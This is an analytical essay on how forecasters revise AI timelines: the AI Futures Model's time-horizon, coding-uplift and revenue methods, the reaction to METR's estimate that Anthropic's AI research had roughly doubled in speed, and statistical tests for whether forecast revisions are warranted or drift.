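The AI Futures Model replaced both April models. Its central quantity is effective compute, the computing power needed to train an AI of a given ability using the methods of a fixed reference year. Effective compute grows when companies use more computing power or when better methods get more out of the same amount.

AI Futures Project describes three stages. In the first, the forecaster chooses the time horizon that an Automated Coder needs, and the horizon trend converts this into a level of effective compute. The model then simulates the growth of effective compute until it reaches that level. The simulation uses projections of computing power and research staff, and accounts for the help that AI gives researchers. In the second stage, AI's research taste improves until it matches the best human researcher's.

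The third stage runs from there to superintelligence. Its speed depends on whether research taste improves faster than new ideas become harder to find. In the group's earlier takeoff model, each doubling of research speed took about 70% as long as the last. In the new model's median case, if better taste were the only driver, each doubling would take 20% longer than the last, though in 38% of runs the doublings get faster.

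With Lifland's inputs all at their medians, the old time-horizon model put the superhuman coder in January 2027 on the superexponential trend and September 2028 on the exponential. The new model put it in December 2031. The group broke down the five-year difference from the earlier date roughly as follows:

| Change | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| New estimates of various inputs, mostly about horizon growth | 1 year | About 0.6 years of this came from 80% horizons growing more slowly than forecast |
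| Less benefit from AI's help before coding is fully automated | 2 years | The old model ignored diminishing returns to research and had too large a speed-up from early AI help |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year | New projections for the leading company |
| Computing power for experiments | 1 year | The old model treated labour as the only input to software progress |

Researchers find the easy improvements first, so the same effort later produces less. The old model left out these diminishing returns. If AI doubled the pace of software research and kept it there, software efficiency in the model would grow twice as fast forever. Half of the excessive speed-up came from the bug that titotal had found, and half came from a choice of method that the group now thought too optimistic.

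So only about seven months of the five years came from a measurement that had fallen short of the forecast. That comparison used only the 80% horizon, which left out Claude Opus 4.5's strong result on the 50% horizon. The group said that better modelling had changed its views more than new evidence had.

The shape of the trend still mattered a lot in the new model. When Kokotajlo kept his other inputs but switched to a plain exponential, the forecast date for the Automated Coder moved five years later, to 2034. With a doubling time of about four months, in line with the most recent data, the exponential gave a date of 2030.

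### What changed in April 2026

Three months later the group moved its dates for the Automated Coder earlier. AI Futures Project lists four main changes to the inputs:

| Input | Change | Source of the change |
|---|---|---|
| METR's time-horizon data | Version 1.0 replaced by 1.1 | Measurement |
| AI models covered | Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 added | Measurement |
| Present doubling time | From 5.5 months to 4 (Kokotajlo) or 4.5 (Lifland) | Judgement, based on the new data and a second look at the old |
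| 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder | From 3 years to 1 (Kokotajlo only) | Judgement, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him |

A simplified calculation shows roughly how much each judgement affects the date. If the 80% horizon is one hour, an illustrative figure, and grows exponentially, a horizon of three work-years is 12.6 doublings away. That takes 69 months at 5.5 months per doubling and 50 months at 4 months per doubling, which is 19 months sooner. Lowering the requirement to one work-year removes 1.6 doublings, which brings the date forward about six more months at the faster rate. The full model would give different numbers, but the doubling time would probably still account for most of the change. Lifland's date moved at least as far as Kokotajlo's without any listed change to his required horizon.

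The case for the shorter doubling time is fairly good. In December, Kokotajlo thought it more likely than not that the trend would slow within a year or two, because companies could not keep increasing one kind of training as quickly as before. The newly tested models stayed on the fast trend, so he had a specific reason to change his mind.

The lower requirement is harder to assess. If an AI is more useful than its measured horizon suggests, a shorter horizon may well be enough to automate coding. But Opus 4.6 had already raised the trend as a data point, and the forecasters then lowered the horizon that the trend had to reach because the same model impressed them. Both inferences may be sound, but they are not independent evidence.

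### Coding uplift

The main weakness of time horizons is that nobody knows what horizon an Automated Coder needs, or whether any finite horizon would be enough, and more data will not fix this. METR's measurements are also getting harder to make, because longer tasks cost more to build and take people longer to complete. Kokotajlo wrote in December that he would rather extrapolate coding uplift if there were data for it. Coding uplift is how many times faster engineers work with AI help than without it.

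By August 2026, AI Futures Project thought it had enough data to try extrapolating uplift to a date. The simple version of the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means that AI gives no help. Kokotajlo's median inputs were a present uplift of 2x, a doubling time of 5 months, and an uplift of 20x at the Automated Coder milestone. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂(19) ≈ 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months. Counting from the middle of August 2026, that gives May 2028.

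The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the other two at Kokotajlo's values.

| Input changed | Months needed | Date of Automated Coder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21 | May 2028 |
| Present uplift 1.04x | 44 | April 2030 |
| Present uplift 1.5x | 26 | October 2028 |
| Present uplift 4x | 13 | September 2027 |
| Doubling time 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| Doubling time 8 months | 34 | June 2029 |
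| Automated Coder at 10x | 16 | December 2027 |
| Automated Coder at 32x | 25 | September 2028 |
| Automated Coder at 100x | 33 | May 2029 |

The date is least sensitive to the required uplift. Raising the requirement from 10x to 100x delays the date by only 17 months, while a tenfold increase in the doubling time would make the wait ten times as long. This is an advantage over using time horizons, where Lifland's 80% range for the requirement ran from a month to more than a thousand years. The full model's median for the required uplift was 32x. Kokotajlo used a lower figure because companies can also use AI for coding tasks that it does less efficiently than people, a possibility the full model ignores.

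The present uplift affects the forecast date most when it is small, and the evidence for its size is poor. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04x and 1.2x, but METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. An internal survey at Anthropic in April 2026 gave an average of 4x. Greenblatt privately estimated 1.7x for all AI research labour, and the figure for coding alone would presumably be higher. Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between sources that would put the Automated Coder anywhere from 2027 to 2030 if taken at face value.

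Kokotajlo started his estimate of the doubling time from two surveys at Anthropic. The first, for a model released in September 2025, gave a median uplift of 1.25x among heavy users of the company's coding tool. The second, seven months later, gave 4x. Uplift minus one therefore rose twelvefold, from 0.25 to 3, which means it doubled about every two months. The later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's long-term trend, and correcting for this lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months. He then chose 5 months, partly in deference to Lifland and Greenblatt, who thought growth was slower.

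He argued that exaggeration by Anthropic's staff would not affect the growth rate unless they had been exaggerating more over time. That is true if they exaggerate uplift minus one by the same factor each time. But the two surveys used different averages and the first covered an unusual group, so some of the rise may come from these differences. The early figure is also so close to 1 that a small error in it would greatly change the growth estimate. If the true uplift in September 2025 was 1.1x, uplift minus one rose thirtyfold over the seven months instead of twelvefold.

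Kokotajlo's 5-month doubling time roughly agrees with his other input, a rise from 1.25x in September 2025 to 2x in August 2026. The gain above 1x grows from 0.25 to 1, which is two doublings in eleven months, or 5.5 months each.

His published median was November 2027, about six months earlier than the simple sum gives. It came from the full model, which combines uplift with two other methods. In that model, uplift speeds up as AI gets close to doing every coding task. He also moved the result a month earlier to account for how fast events were running relative to *AI 2027*.

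Some of the August changes made the dates later. The old code had treated the current rate of progress as what people would achieve without AI, then added AI's help on top, which made its dates too early. The group corrected this and also began to simulate the time needed to train a new model before a better method can take effect, which slowed the takeoff. These changes partly offset the ones that made dates earlier, and the overall revision was small.

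### Revenue

The third method uses the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer. In December 2025 the group had tried a crude version, which started with AI revenue of about $20 billion and assumed it would keep multiplying by 4.1 each year. At that rate, revenue would reach $100 trillion, roughly the size of the world economy, at the end of 2031.

The August version links revenue to ability, as measured by the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. Revenue had so far grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index. The forecaster guesses what the leading company's revenue will be when it has just built an Automated Coder, and the model finds the date when the index reaches the matching score. If computing power grows more slowly, so do the index and the projected revenue.

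Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year, but the forecasters expected growth to slow soon and used a median of five to seven times a year. If revenue grows sixfold a year, a forecaster who thinks the Automated Coder will come at $1 trillion of revenue gets a date about 15 months later than one who thinks it will come at $100 billion. Choosing between such figures is difficult because the definition of an Automated Coder doesn't specify its maker's revenue.

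Revenue is easy to observe, but it can rise or fall for reasons that have little to do with what the models can do. One reader of AI Futures Project pointed out that competition between companies with similar models could hold revenue down, however capable the models became. Another reader trusted the revenue method least, because much of the revenue in 2026 came from trial projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. The group accepted that its method ignored changes in profit margins and in the share of computing power that companies use to serve customers, and it gave the most weight to uplift.

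### Does agreement between the methods add confidence?

Kokotajlo said he was struck that time horizons, uplift and revenue independently gave basically the same date for the Automated Coder. He had guessed the inputs without working out in his head what results they would give, and took the agreement as "some reason to be somewhat more confident".

Agreement among the three methods should add more confidence if they could have been wrong in different ways. If each method has a typical error of two years and the errors are independent, the average of the three has a typical error of about 14 months. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average has a typical error of about 22 months, which is only slightly better than using one method. Methods with such closely related errors also tend to agree even when they are wrong.

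A strong correlation is likely because all three methods use the same model, with the same projections of computing power and staff, and differ mainly in how they set the level of ability at which coding becomes automated. They also draw on overlapping evidence, since better coding models raise METR's time horizons, make Anthropic's engineers faster and increase subscriptions to Anthropic's coding tool.

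Most importantly, one person, Kokotajlo, chose the inputs to all three. He had been publishing dates for years and knew roughly what he expected, so he could feel without calculating that a doubling time of 10 months was too slow, or that a required horizon of a century was too long. The group acknowledged that it might have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views". It tried not to look at results while choosing inputs, although Lifland saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his.

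The uplift inputs left a lot of room for judgment. Kokotajlo's own reading of the surveys gave a doubling time of about 3.5 months, which would put the Automated Coder in November 2027 on the simple method. He deferred to his colleagues, which moved the date to May 2028. Either choice was reasonable, and estimates of the present uplift could have differed much more.

The agreement between the methods is mostly evidence that Kokotajlo's views are consistent, and weaker evidence that they are correct. If his guesses about horizons, uplift and revenue had given 2027, 2031 and 2040, he would have learned that his beliefs did not fit together. A stronger test would have a different forecaster set the inputs for each method, without seeing the others' results. Kokotajlo narrowed his distribution only slightly, which seems about right.

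### Adjusting the output by judgement

The last step is the least formal, and the three forecasters have done it differently. In December 2025 Kokotajlo's intuition conflicted with the model. He could not believe that the Automated Coder was more than five years away, given how much had changed in the previous five, but he suspected that this intuition was wrong. He also had private information that suggested earlier dates. He kept the model's median but widened the range on both sides, giving a 9% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050.

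Halstead turned some of his adjustments into rules. Because the model leaves out the automation of chip research, he gave each simulated future a maximum takeoff length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years or no limit. To allow for unknown bottlenecks, he also gave each takeoff a 25% chance of a six-month minimum length. These numbers are guesses, but other people can see and change them.

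Lifland usually moves the model's coding dates later to allow for undiscovered mistakes. This helped in April 2025, because corrections made afterward brought the time-horizon model close to his own median of 2030. In August 2026 he made a smaller allowance, reasoning that the group had tested the new model much better. By November, METR's estimate of research acceleration had led Lifland and colleagues to much earlier dates, so this time the allowance had probably moved his date in the wrong direction.

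## What forecasters do when evidence contradicts their model

METR published the estimate on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They also reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were very unsure of the figure and would not have been surprised by either 1.3x or 3x.

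Most of the public evidence comes from the AECI, Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's models gained about 15 points a year on it before October 2025 and about 29 points a year afterwards, according to a chart in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网. METR estimated the ratio of the new rate to the old at 1.9x, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5x to 2.8x. Other analyses of the scores gave ratios from 1.1x to 2.9x.

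METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though it thought other causes had contributed in late 2025. Lorica reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. Readers cannot check either judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

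Lifland and colleagues calculated that METR's figures imply an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x. (The 1.9x rate is 0.9 above the old one, and 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7.) Their own model simulates this quantity, and in August even Kokotajlo's distribution, the fastest of the group's, gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Yet in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* the group had felt "somewhat more confident" than before, because its methods and evidence had improved.

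### Choosing what to give up

A forecaster whose model conflicts with new evidence can keep the model and discard the simulated futures that don't match the evidence. The forecaster can instead change the model's inputs or structure, or doubt the evidence.

The choice depends partly on how much the forecaster trusted the model beforehand. Suppose a forecaster was 90% sure that the model was sound, and that a speed-up this large had a 4% chance if it was sound and a 40% chance if it was not. The probability of a sound model and a large speed-up was then 3.6% (90% × 4%), and the probability of an unsound model and a large speed-up was 4% (10% × 40%). Once the speed-up has happened, the chance that the model is sound falls from 90% to about 47%. A forecaster who only discards the model's simulated futures that didn't match the evidence is assuming that this chance is 100%.

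### Keeping only the futures that fit

Lifland and colleagues nonetheless began by discarding futures, which statisticians call conditioning. Each run of their model produces its own history of AI-driven speed-up and its own date for a SAR. They kept the runs that had reached 1.7x in November 2026 and took the median SAR date among those. An invented set of five runs shows the procedure:

| Run | Speed-up in May 2026 | Speed-up in November 2026 | SAR arrives |
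|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.02x | 1.1x | 2031 |
| B | 1.1x | 1.3x | 2028 |
| C | 1.05x | 1.7x | January 2027 |
| D | 1.1x | 1.7x | February 2027 |
| E | 1.2x | 1.7x | June 2027 |

The median of all five is June 2027. If the forecaster keeps only those with 1.7x in November, C, D and E remain, and their median is February 2027. If the forecaster also requires 1.2x in May, only E remains, and its date is June 2027.

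The real model behaved the same way. Conditioning on 1.7x gave a SAR median of February 2027, only three months after the group published the forecast. Also conditioning on a speed-up of 1.2x in May 2026 made the date later, because a higher starting point means slower growth since then. Going from 1.2x to 1.7x in six months doubles the gain above 1x about every 3.3 months, and the runs that reached 1.7x had typically been growing faster than that. The forecast therefore depends heavily on the figure for May. METR's 1.9x is not a figure for May, because it is a slope fitted to a whole year of scores.

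METR's findings give another reason to distrust February 2027. In the median surviving run, AI already had the research taste of a median researcher in September 2026. But METR reported that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report METR's later tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In one test, AI models designed new evaluations for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anthropic's internal models may be better at this, but designing a useful evaluation takes something close to research taste, so the surviving runs may have the right speed-up for the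 wrong reason. If few runs combine a 1.7x speed-up with mediocre research taste, the forecasting model's structure is probably at fault.

### The simpler extrapolations

Because the full model had just failed, Lifland and colleagues also tried methods with fewer parts, including a toy model by Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought.

| Method | Date for SAR | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Model, conditioned on 1.7x | February 2027 | The model's structure is right |
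| Research taste, extended in a straight line | July or September 2027 | Progress keeps its recent pace, with no further speed-up |
| Research uplift gained per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 | The gain per point keeps growing as it has recently |
| Davidson's toy model | During 2027 | Software progress alone is enough for a runaway acceleration |
| Automation levels of Anthropic's research tasks | Late 2027 | The recent trend continues, with no further speed-up |
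| Labour uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 | Uplift grows exponentially and staff report it accurately |

The research-taste line has the advantage of not depending on METR's 80% guess. It extends the recent pace of progress, whatever caused it, and still reaches a SAR in 2027. But it isn't independent of the full model, because the group used the conditioned runs to judge which settings for the line were plausible.

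The capabilities index method gives December if Anthropic's staff reported their uplift accurately, and July if AI gave no meaningful help a year ago. As with the figure for May, more help in the past gives a later date.

The authors' shared forecast of a SAR during 2027 fits every method except the extrapolation of staff reports. They also calculated that a 1.7x speed-up was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They published these estimates five days after METR's assessment and warned that the modelling might contain errors. They considered whether changes to the model's inputs and structure might explain its failure, but reached no firm conclusion, so they moved their dates before they had repaired the model. That is reasonable when waiting for a full explanation would mean publishing a date they no longer believed, but readers cannot see how the new dates follow from a corrected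 model.

### Where the correction goes

The choice of repair matters most for what the model predicts after the SAR milestone. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) describes AI research as a loop in which more capable AI supplies more research labour, which adds to total research effort, which produces more capable AI. A forecaster who accepts that progress has sped up must strengthen at least one of these links in the model, unless hiring or some other input also grew faster.

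Davidson made his largest change to his estimate of how much extra labour more capable models provide. Anthropic's models had made about two years' worth of ordinary progress, and this had produced far more extra labour than he expected. He made a small change to his estimate of how much extra labour adds to total effort. Anthropic had doubled its pace while its computing power grew at the usual rate, which could hardly have happened if extra labour were almost useless without more computing power. But a shortage of computing power for experiments could still limit progress to several times today's pace. He also thought that a given effort now produced slightly more progress than he had assumed, since METR attributed some of the acceleration to other causes.

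He concluded that full automation of AI research was much closer than he had thought, but that the case for an intelligence explosion afterwards had become only moderately stronger. He was less confident of one than the AI Futures Project seemed to be. Someone could therefore accept all of METR's findings, move the SAR date to 2027, and still expect a fairly slow takeoff.

### From doubled progress to tenfold labour

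Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that doubling progress requires a far larger increase in research labour. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted material.

1. Progress comes from computing power and from better software. If computing power grows no faster than before, software has to improve more than twice as fast for the total to double. It must improve 3 times as fast if it used to supply half of all progress, and 2.5 times as fast if it supplied two-thirds. Cotra used a range of 2–3x, to allow for doubt about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
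2. Researchers need computing power to test their ideas, so labour is only one input to software progress. Cotra assumed a Cobb-Douglas function, a standard formula in economics, with both inputs about equally important:

   software progress = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5

If compute for experiments stays on its old path, labour must rise by the square of the speed-up, or 4–9x. Returns to research also diminish, so after months of faster progress, keeping up the pace takes still more labour. Cotra's rough estimate of the uplift needed today was 10x.

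A 10x labour uplift means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people. In August, Kokotajlo's median inputs were a coding uplift of 2x and a doubling time of five months, which would give only about 2.4x by early November. The uplift for all research work should be lower than for coding alone, so if Cotra is right, the August inputs were too low by at least a factor of four.

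The result is sensitive to each assumption. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time, starting from a doubled overall pace and software supplying half of earlier progress. It leaves out the third step.

| Assumption changed | Labour uplift needed |
|---|---|
| None | 9x |
| Software supplied two-thirds of earlier progress | 6.3x |
| AI-driven speed-up of 1.7x instead of 2x | 5.8x |
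| AI-driven speed-up of 1.4x instead of 2x | 3.2x |
| Exponent on labour 0.6 (compute 0.4) | 6.2x |
| Exponent on labour 0.4 (compute 0.6) | 16x |

Cotra noted that 10x "lines up surprisingly well" with informal reports from Anthropic's staff, who put their uplift at about 12x. But the calculation can give anything from 3x to 16x, so it would have matched many different reports.

The staff reports are weak evidence. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and thought the report's staff survey showed little about the level of risk. METR objected to the sample size and the framing of the questions, and cited its own research showing that such answers tend to be badly calibrated. The 12x figure also cannot be used to check the extrapolation of staff reports in the earlier table, since both depend on the same people judging their own speed.

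### Reasons to move less

The capability index may exaggerate the change. When METR included models from all developers in its analysis, the speed-up fell from 1.9x to 1.4x. METR said the index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, in which case Anthropic has sped up by less than 1.9x, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. The scores also become less informative as models approach the maximum on the benchmarks, which many now do.

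A LessWrong user replotted METR's chart in *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) and found that the points also fit a single jump with Mythos, Anthropic's larger family of models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. A one-off jump is weak evidence about future growth, so if this reading is right, forecasters should extend the 1.63x trend rather than 1.9x. That acceleration is still large. Even if AI caused only 80% of it, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.5x.

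The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised a more serious objection in a November 2026 comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024). OpenAI's progress on the public version of the index had also roughly doubled in speed around the middle or end of 2024, when the company introduced models trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's progress did not speed up until late 2025. Each company has sped up once, by about the same factor, so the fastest models overall are not improving at four times the original rate. Anthropic may have benefited later from the same training method.

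In its public findings, METR partly agrees with this, since it thought non-AI causes had contributed in late 2025, but it disagrees about what was keeping the pace high by October 2026. The benchmark scores can't settle that disagreement, because OpenAI's faster trend also continued in a roughly straight line after 2024, when AI agents were too weak to be the cause. If nostalgebraist is right, there is nothing for Cotra's calculation to explain and no reason to expect the acceleration to compound. A forecaster who was already extending the industry's post-2024 trend would also have less reason to change their dates.

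Others hardly changed their forecasts because they had expected something of the kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, made only minor changes (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI). METR's surprise surprised him more than its findings did. Part of the news was already public, since Anthropic had published an estimate of at least 1.5x with its Claude Opus 5.5 model six weeks earlier. A dated number is better evidence of foresight than a claim made afterwards, and Mowshowitz cites one from Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. At the low end of METR's range, 1.3x overall with 80% of the acceleration due to AI, the AI-driven speed-up would be 1.24x, which is within Greenblatt's range.

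### Updating on evidence that only insiders have seen

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from the assessment. METR reports that the stated purpose was to withhold confidential details that might help other developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it could state its main conclusions freely. It lists estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks and forecasts for future models among the things it saw but could not describe.

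Public wording can be a poor guide to what a company believes. In August, Anthropic's public risk report described the speed-up from AI as "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under two and Anthropic thought it "plausible" that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97x from one of the private indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR judged it plausible that models from July had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

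The AI Futures Project published its forecast in the same month. If Anthropic's private estimate measured roughly what the group's model simulates, Kokotajlo's distribution gave a probability of under 4% to a speed-up that the company thought it might already have. Much of the surprise in November would then have been about what was already happening when the forecast was published. Better access to Anthropic's data might have prevented that surprise, but better modelling of the future would not have.

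An outsider has to decide how far to trust METR. A reader might give an 80% chance of a SAR by the end of 2027 if METR is right about AI's role, and 20% if it is wrong. If the reader is 70% confident that METR is right, the overall chance is 62%. If that confidence drops to 40%, the overall chance falls to 44% and the reader's median moves beyond 2027, even though nothing about AI has changed.

Several facts bear on that trust. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it gave METR free use of its models for the work. One member of METR's team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion on it.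 None of this suggests that METR's judgement was dishonest, and Mowshowitz thinks the public case is weaker than the one METR saw. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations", so full publication might not have ended the argument.

The forecasters who moved their dates in November do not count as separate confirmations, because Cotra, Davidson and the AI Futures Project all relied heavily on METR's assessment and an error in it would affect them all. Mowshowitz supports a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least let a second group examine the evidence. METR's tests of public models are easier for others to repeat, but they do not cover the unreleased models that show the acceleration most clearly. If Anthropic releases those models, outsiders will be able to score them and check the slope,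 but they still won't be able to tell from the scores how much of the acceleration was due to AI.

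## How to tell a warranted revision from drift

Lifland's November forecast put a SAR at least two years earlier than his forecast from less than three months before. A revision that large can be the right response to strong evidence, or it can mean that the forecaster is overreacting to news. Probability theory helps to tell these apart. It requires today's probability that an event happens by a fixed date to equal the average of the probabilities the forecaster expects to hold later, so a forecaster who can foresee a revision should already have made it.

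Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some milestone arrives by the end of 2030, and a new AI model is due next month. She gives the model a 30% chance of being impressive, which would raise her probability to 80%. To be consistent, she must expect to drop to about 37% if it disappoints, because 30% × 80% + 70% × 37% is about 50%. If she would stay at 50% after a disappointment, her later probabilities average 59%, so she should say 59% today.

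She will probably revise downwards, since a disappointment is the more likely result. This is consistent with the rule because the less likely upward revision would be larger. The rule requires only that the possible revisions, weighted by their probabilities, average to zero.

### Why a median date can slip every year

The rule applies to probabilities and to mean dates. It does not apply to medians, which are what AI forecasters usually publish.

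Suppose a milestone that hasn't yet arrived has the same chance of arriving every year, about 12.9%. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after five years is 0.871⁵, or about 50%, so the median arrival date is five years away. If a year passes without arrival, the chances for the following years are the same as before, so the median is still five years away. The forecaster's date is now a year later, and it will move another year later if the milestone doesn't arrive next year either.

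Her probabilities still obey the rule. The original date is now four years away, and the chance of arrival by then has fallen from 50% to 42.6%. At the start she gave a 12.9% chance to arrival within the year, which would have taken that probability to 100%, and an 87.1% chance to no arrival, which takes it to 42.6%:

12.9% × 1 + 87.1% × 42.6% = 50%

Medians do not average out in the same way. After a year, her date is either one year from the starting point (12.9% chance) or six years from it (87.1%). The average is about 5.4 years, but her original median was five.

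Earlier and later revisions to a mean date would balance on average, but a mean date is hard to state for AI. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave a 6% chance of no AGI by 2050, and the mean depends heavily on whether AGI in those cases arrives in 2060, in 3000 or never.

A forecaster's date can slip even faster if she is unsure of the yearly chance of arrival. If she thinks it is equally likely to be 20% or 5%, her median is about 6.0 years away. A year without arrival makes the 5% figure more plausible and raises her median wait to about 6.4 years, so her date is now nearly a year and a half later than it was a year ago. When a reader of AI Futures Project asked whether another year of data should narrow the forecast, Lifland replied that on average it should, "or else we're messing something up". But he thought the uncertainty could easily grow if progress looked slow, because the remaining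 probability would spread over more years.

A forecaster's date can slip by a year every year without her having made a mistake. If the chance of advanced AI arriving is a constant 12.9% each year, there is a 25% probability that she will still be saying "five years" after a decade. That probability falls to 1.6% after thirty years, by which point she should seriously doubt the 12.9%.

### Has AI always been twenty years away?

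The best-known evidence on slipping dates comes from Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They used a database of 257 predictions made since 1950, of which 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single date, using the midpoint of a range, the year given a 50% chance, or the median answer to a survey. If a predictor mentioned only a weaker AI or a superintelligent one, Armstrong used that date unchanged.

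Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of these (34%) put AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 others (39%). The 15 predictions whose dates had already passed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that experts did no better than anyone else, and that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors as the failed ones. They found little support for another popular theory, that people predict AI will arrive near the end of their own lives. Only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

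The finding about experts came from a misread spreadsheet. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the public data had no column for expertise. The column they had apparently used recorded whether a prediction relied on "expert authority" instead of, say, a model or an argument. Ray Kurzweil and at least four other people therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that this was an error, and Armstrong recounted the predictions by the predictor's field:

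| Group | AI in 10–25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups differ, although each is small. AGI researchers may expect AGI sooner because they know more about it, or they may have chosen the field because they already expected it to succeed.

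The comparison with failed predictions has a separate fault, which AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains. A prediction can have failed only if its date has passed, so short-range predictions are over-represented among the failures. Suppose that in 1980, 1990 and 2000 people split evenly between forecasts of 10, 20 and 30 years. By 2011, half of the failed predictions would be ten-year ones, although these were only a third of all predictions. If the failures resemble the whole set, as Armstrong and Sotala found, then people's predictions have probably changed over time, which is nearly the opposite of what they inferred.

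AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, also cleaned the data. According to its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, it removed duplicates, survey results and other doubtful entries and added a few missing predictions, leaving 65. Predictions made before 2000 put AI about as far ahead as those made after, but most of them were made within twenty years of each other. Six predictions from before 1980 were all more optimistic than the median of 30 years. Yet in a survey of 63 researchers in the 1970s, the median answer was fifty years. AI Impacts also found that people who volunteer a public prediction tend to give a date roughly a decade earlier than similar people answering a survey. Early AI researchers' reputation for wild optimism may therefore owe a good deal to which of them made public predictions.

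The claim that advanced AI is "always 15 to 25 years away" is too strong, since about two-thirds of the predictions fell outside that range. Even if it were true, it would not prove drift. Someone who believes that AI has a constant yearly chance of arriving, with a median of twenty years, has an 18% chance of still saying "twenty years" after half a century. AI Impacts notes that some reasonable starting beliefs look the same after time has passed. Still, a great deal happened in AI over those decades, and a forecaster whose estimate of the years remaining never changed would have to explain why none of it mattered.

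### A test for too much movement

Armstrong and Sotala's data are mostly single predictions by different people. A better test needs the same person's probabilities for the same event over time. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, derived one from the rule against predictable revision. It compares two quantities:

- **Movement** is the sum of the squared changes in the probability p.
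- **Uncertainty** is p(1 − p), which is largest at 50% and zero at 0% and 100%.

Consistent forecasters who keep changing their minds should also become more certain, on average, because their expected movement equals the expected fall in their uncertainty. If the probability goes from p to q, movement minus the fall in uncertainty is (2p − 1)(p − q). For a consistent forecaster, q equals p on average, so this difference averages zero.

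An invented forecaster gives these five probabilities for one event:

| Probability | Squared change | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | – | 0.25 |
| 30% | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| 15% | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |
| 35% | 0.04 | 0.2275 |
| 60% | 0.0625 | 0.24 |

Movement is 0.165, while uncertainty has fallen by only 0.01. The two have to match only on average, so a gap in one series of forecasts doesn't prove drift. Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with someone who watches two coin tosses and forecasts the probability that both are heads. If the first toss is heads, the probability goes from 25% to 50% and then to 0% or 100%, and movement is 5/16. If the first toss is tails, the probability drops to 0%, and movement is 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty, although no single sequence of tosses produces that amount of movement.

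A consistent forecaster who starts at 50% and eventually learns the answer will have an average movement of 0.25, so the invented path's 0.165 is unremarkable. Augenblick and Rabin show that a single path starting at 50% would need movement of about 2.07 to give 95% confidence that the forecaster is inconsistent, though they suspect the true threshold is nearer 1.3. For a collection of forecasts, they recommend a total movement of at least 3, which would take about eighteen paths like the invented one.

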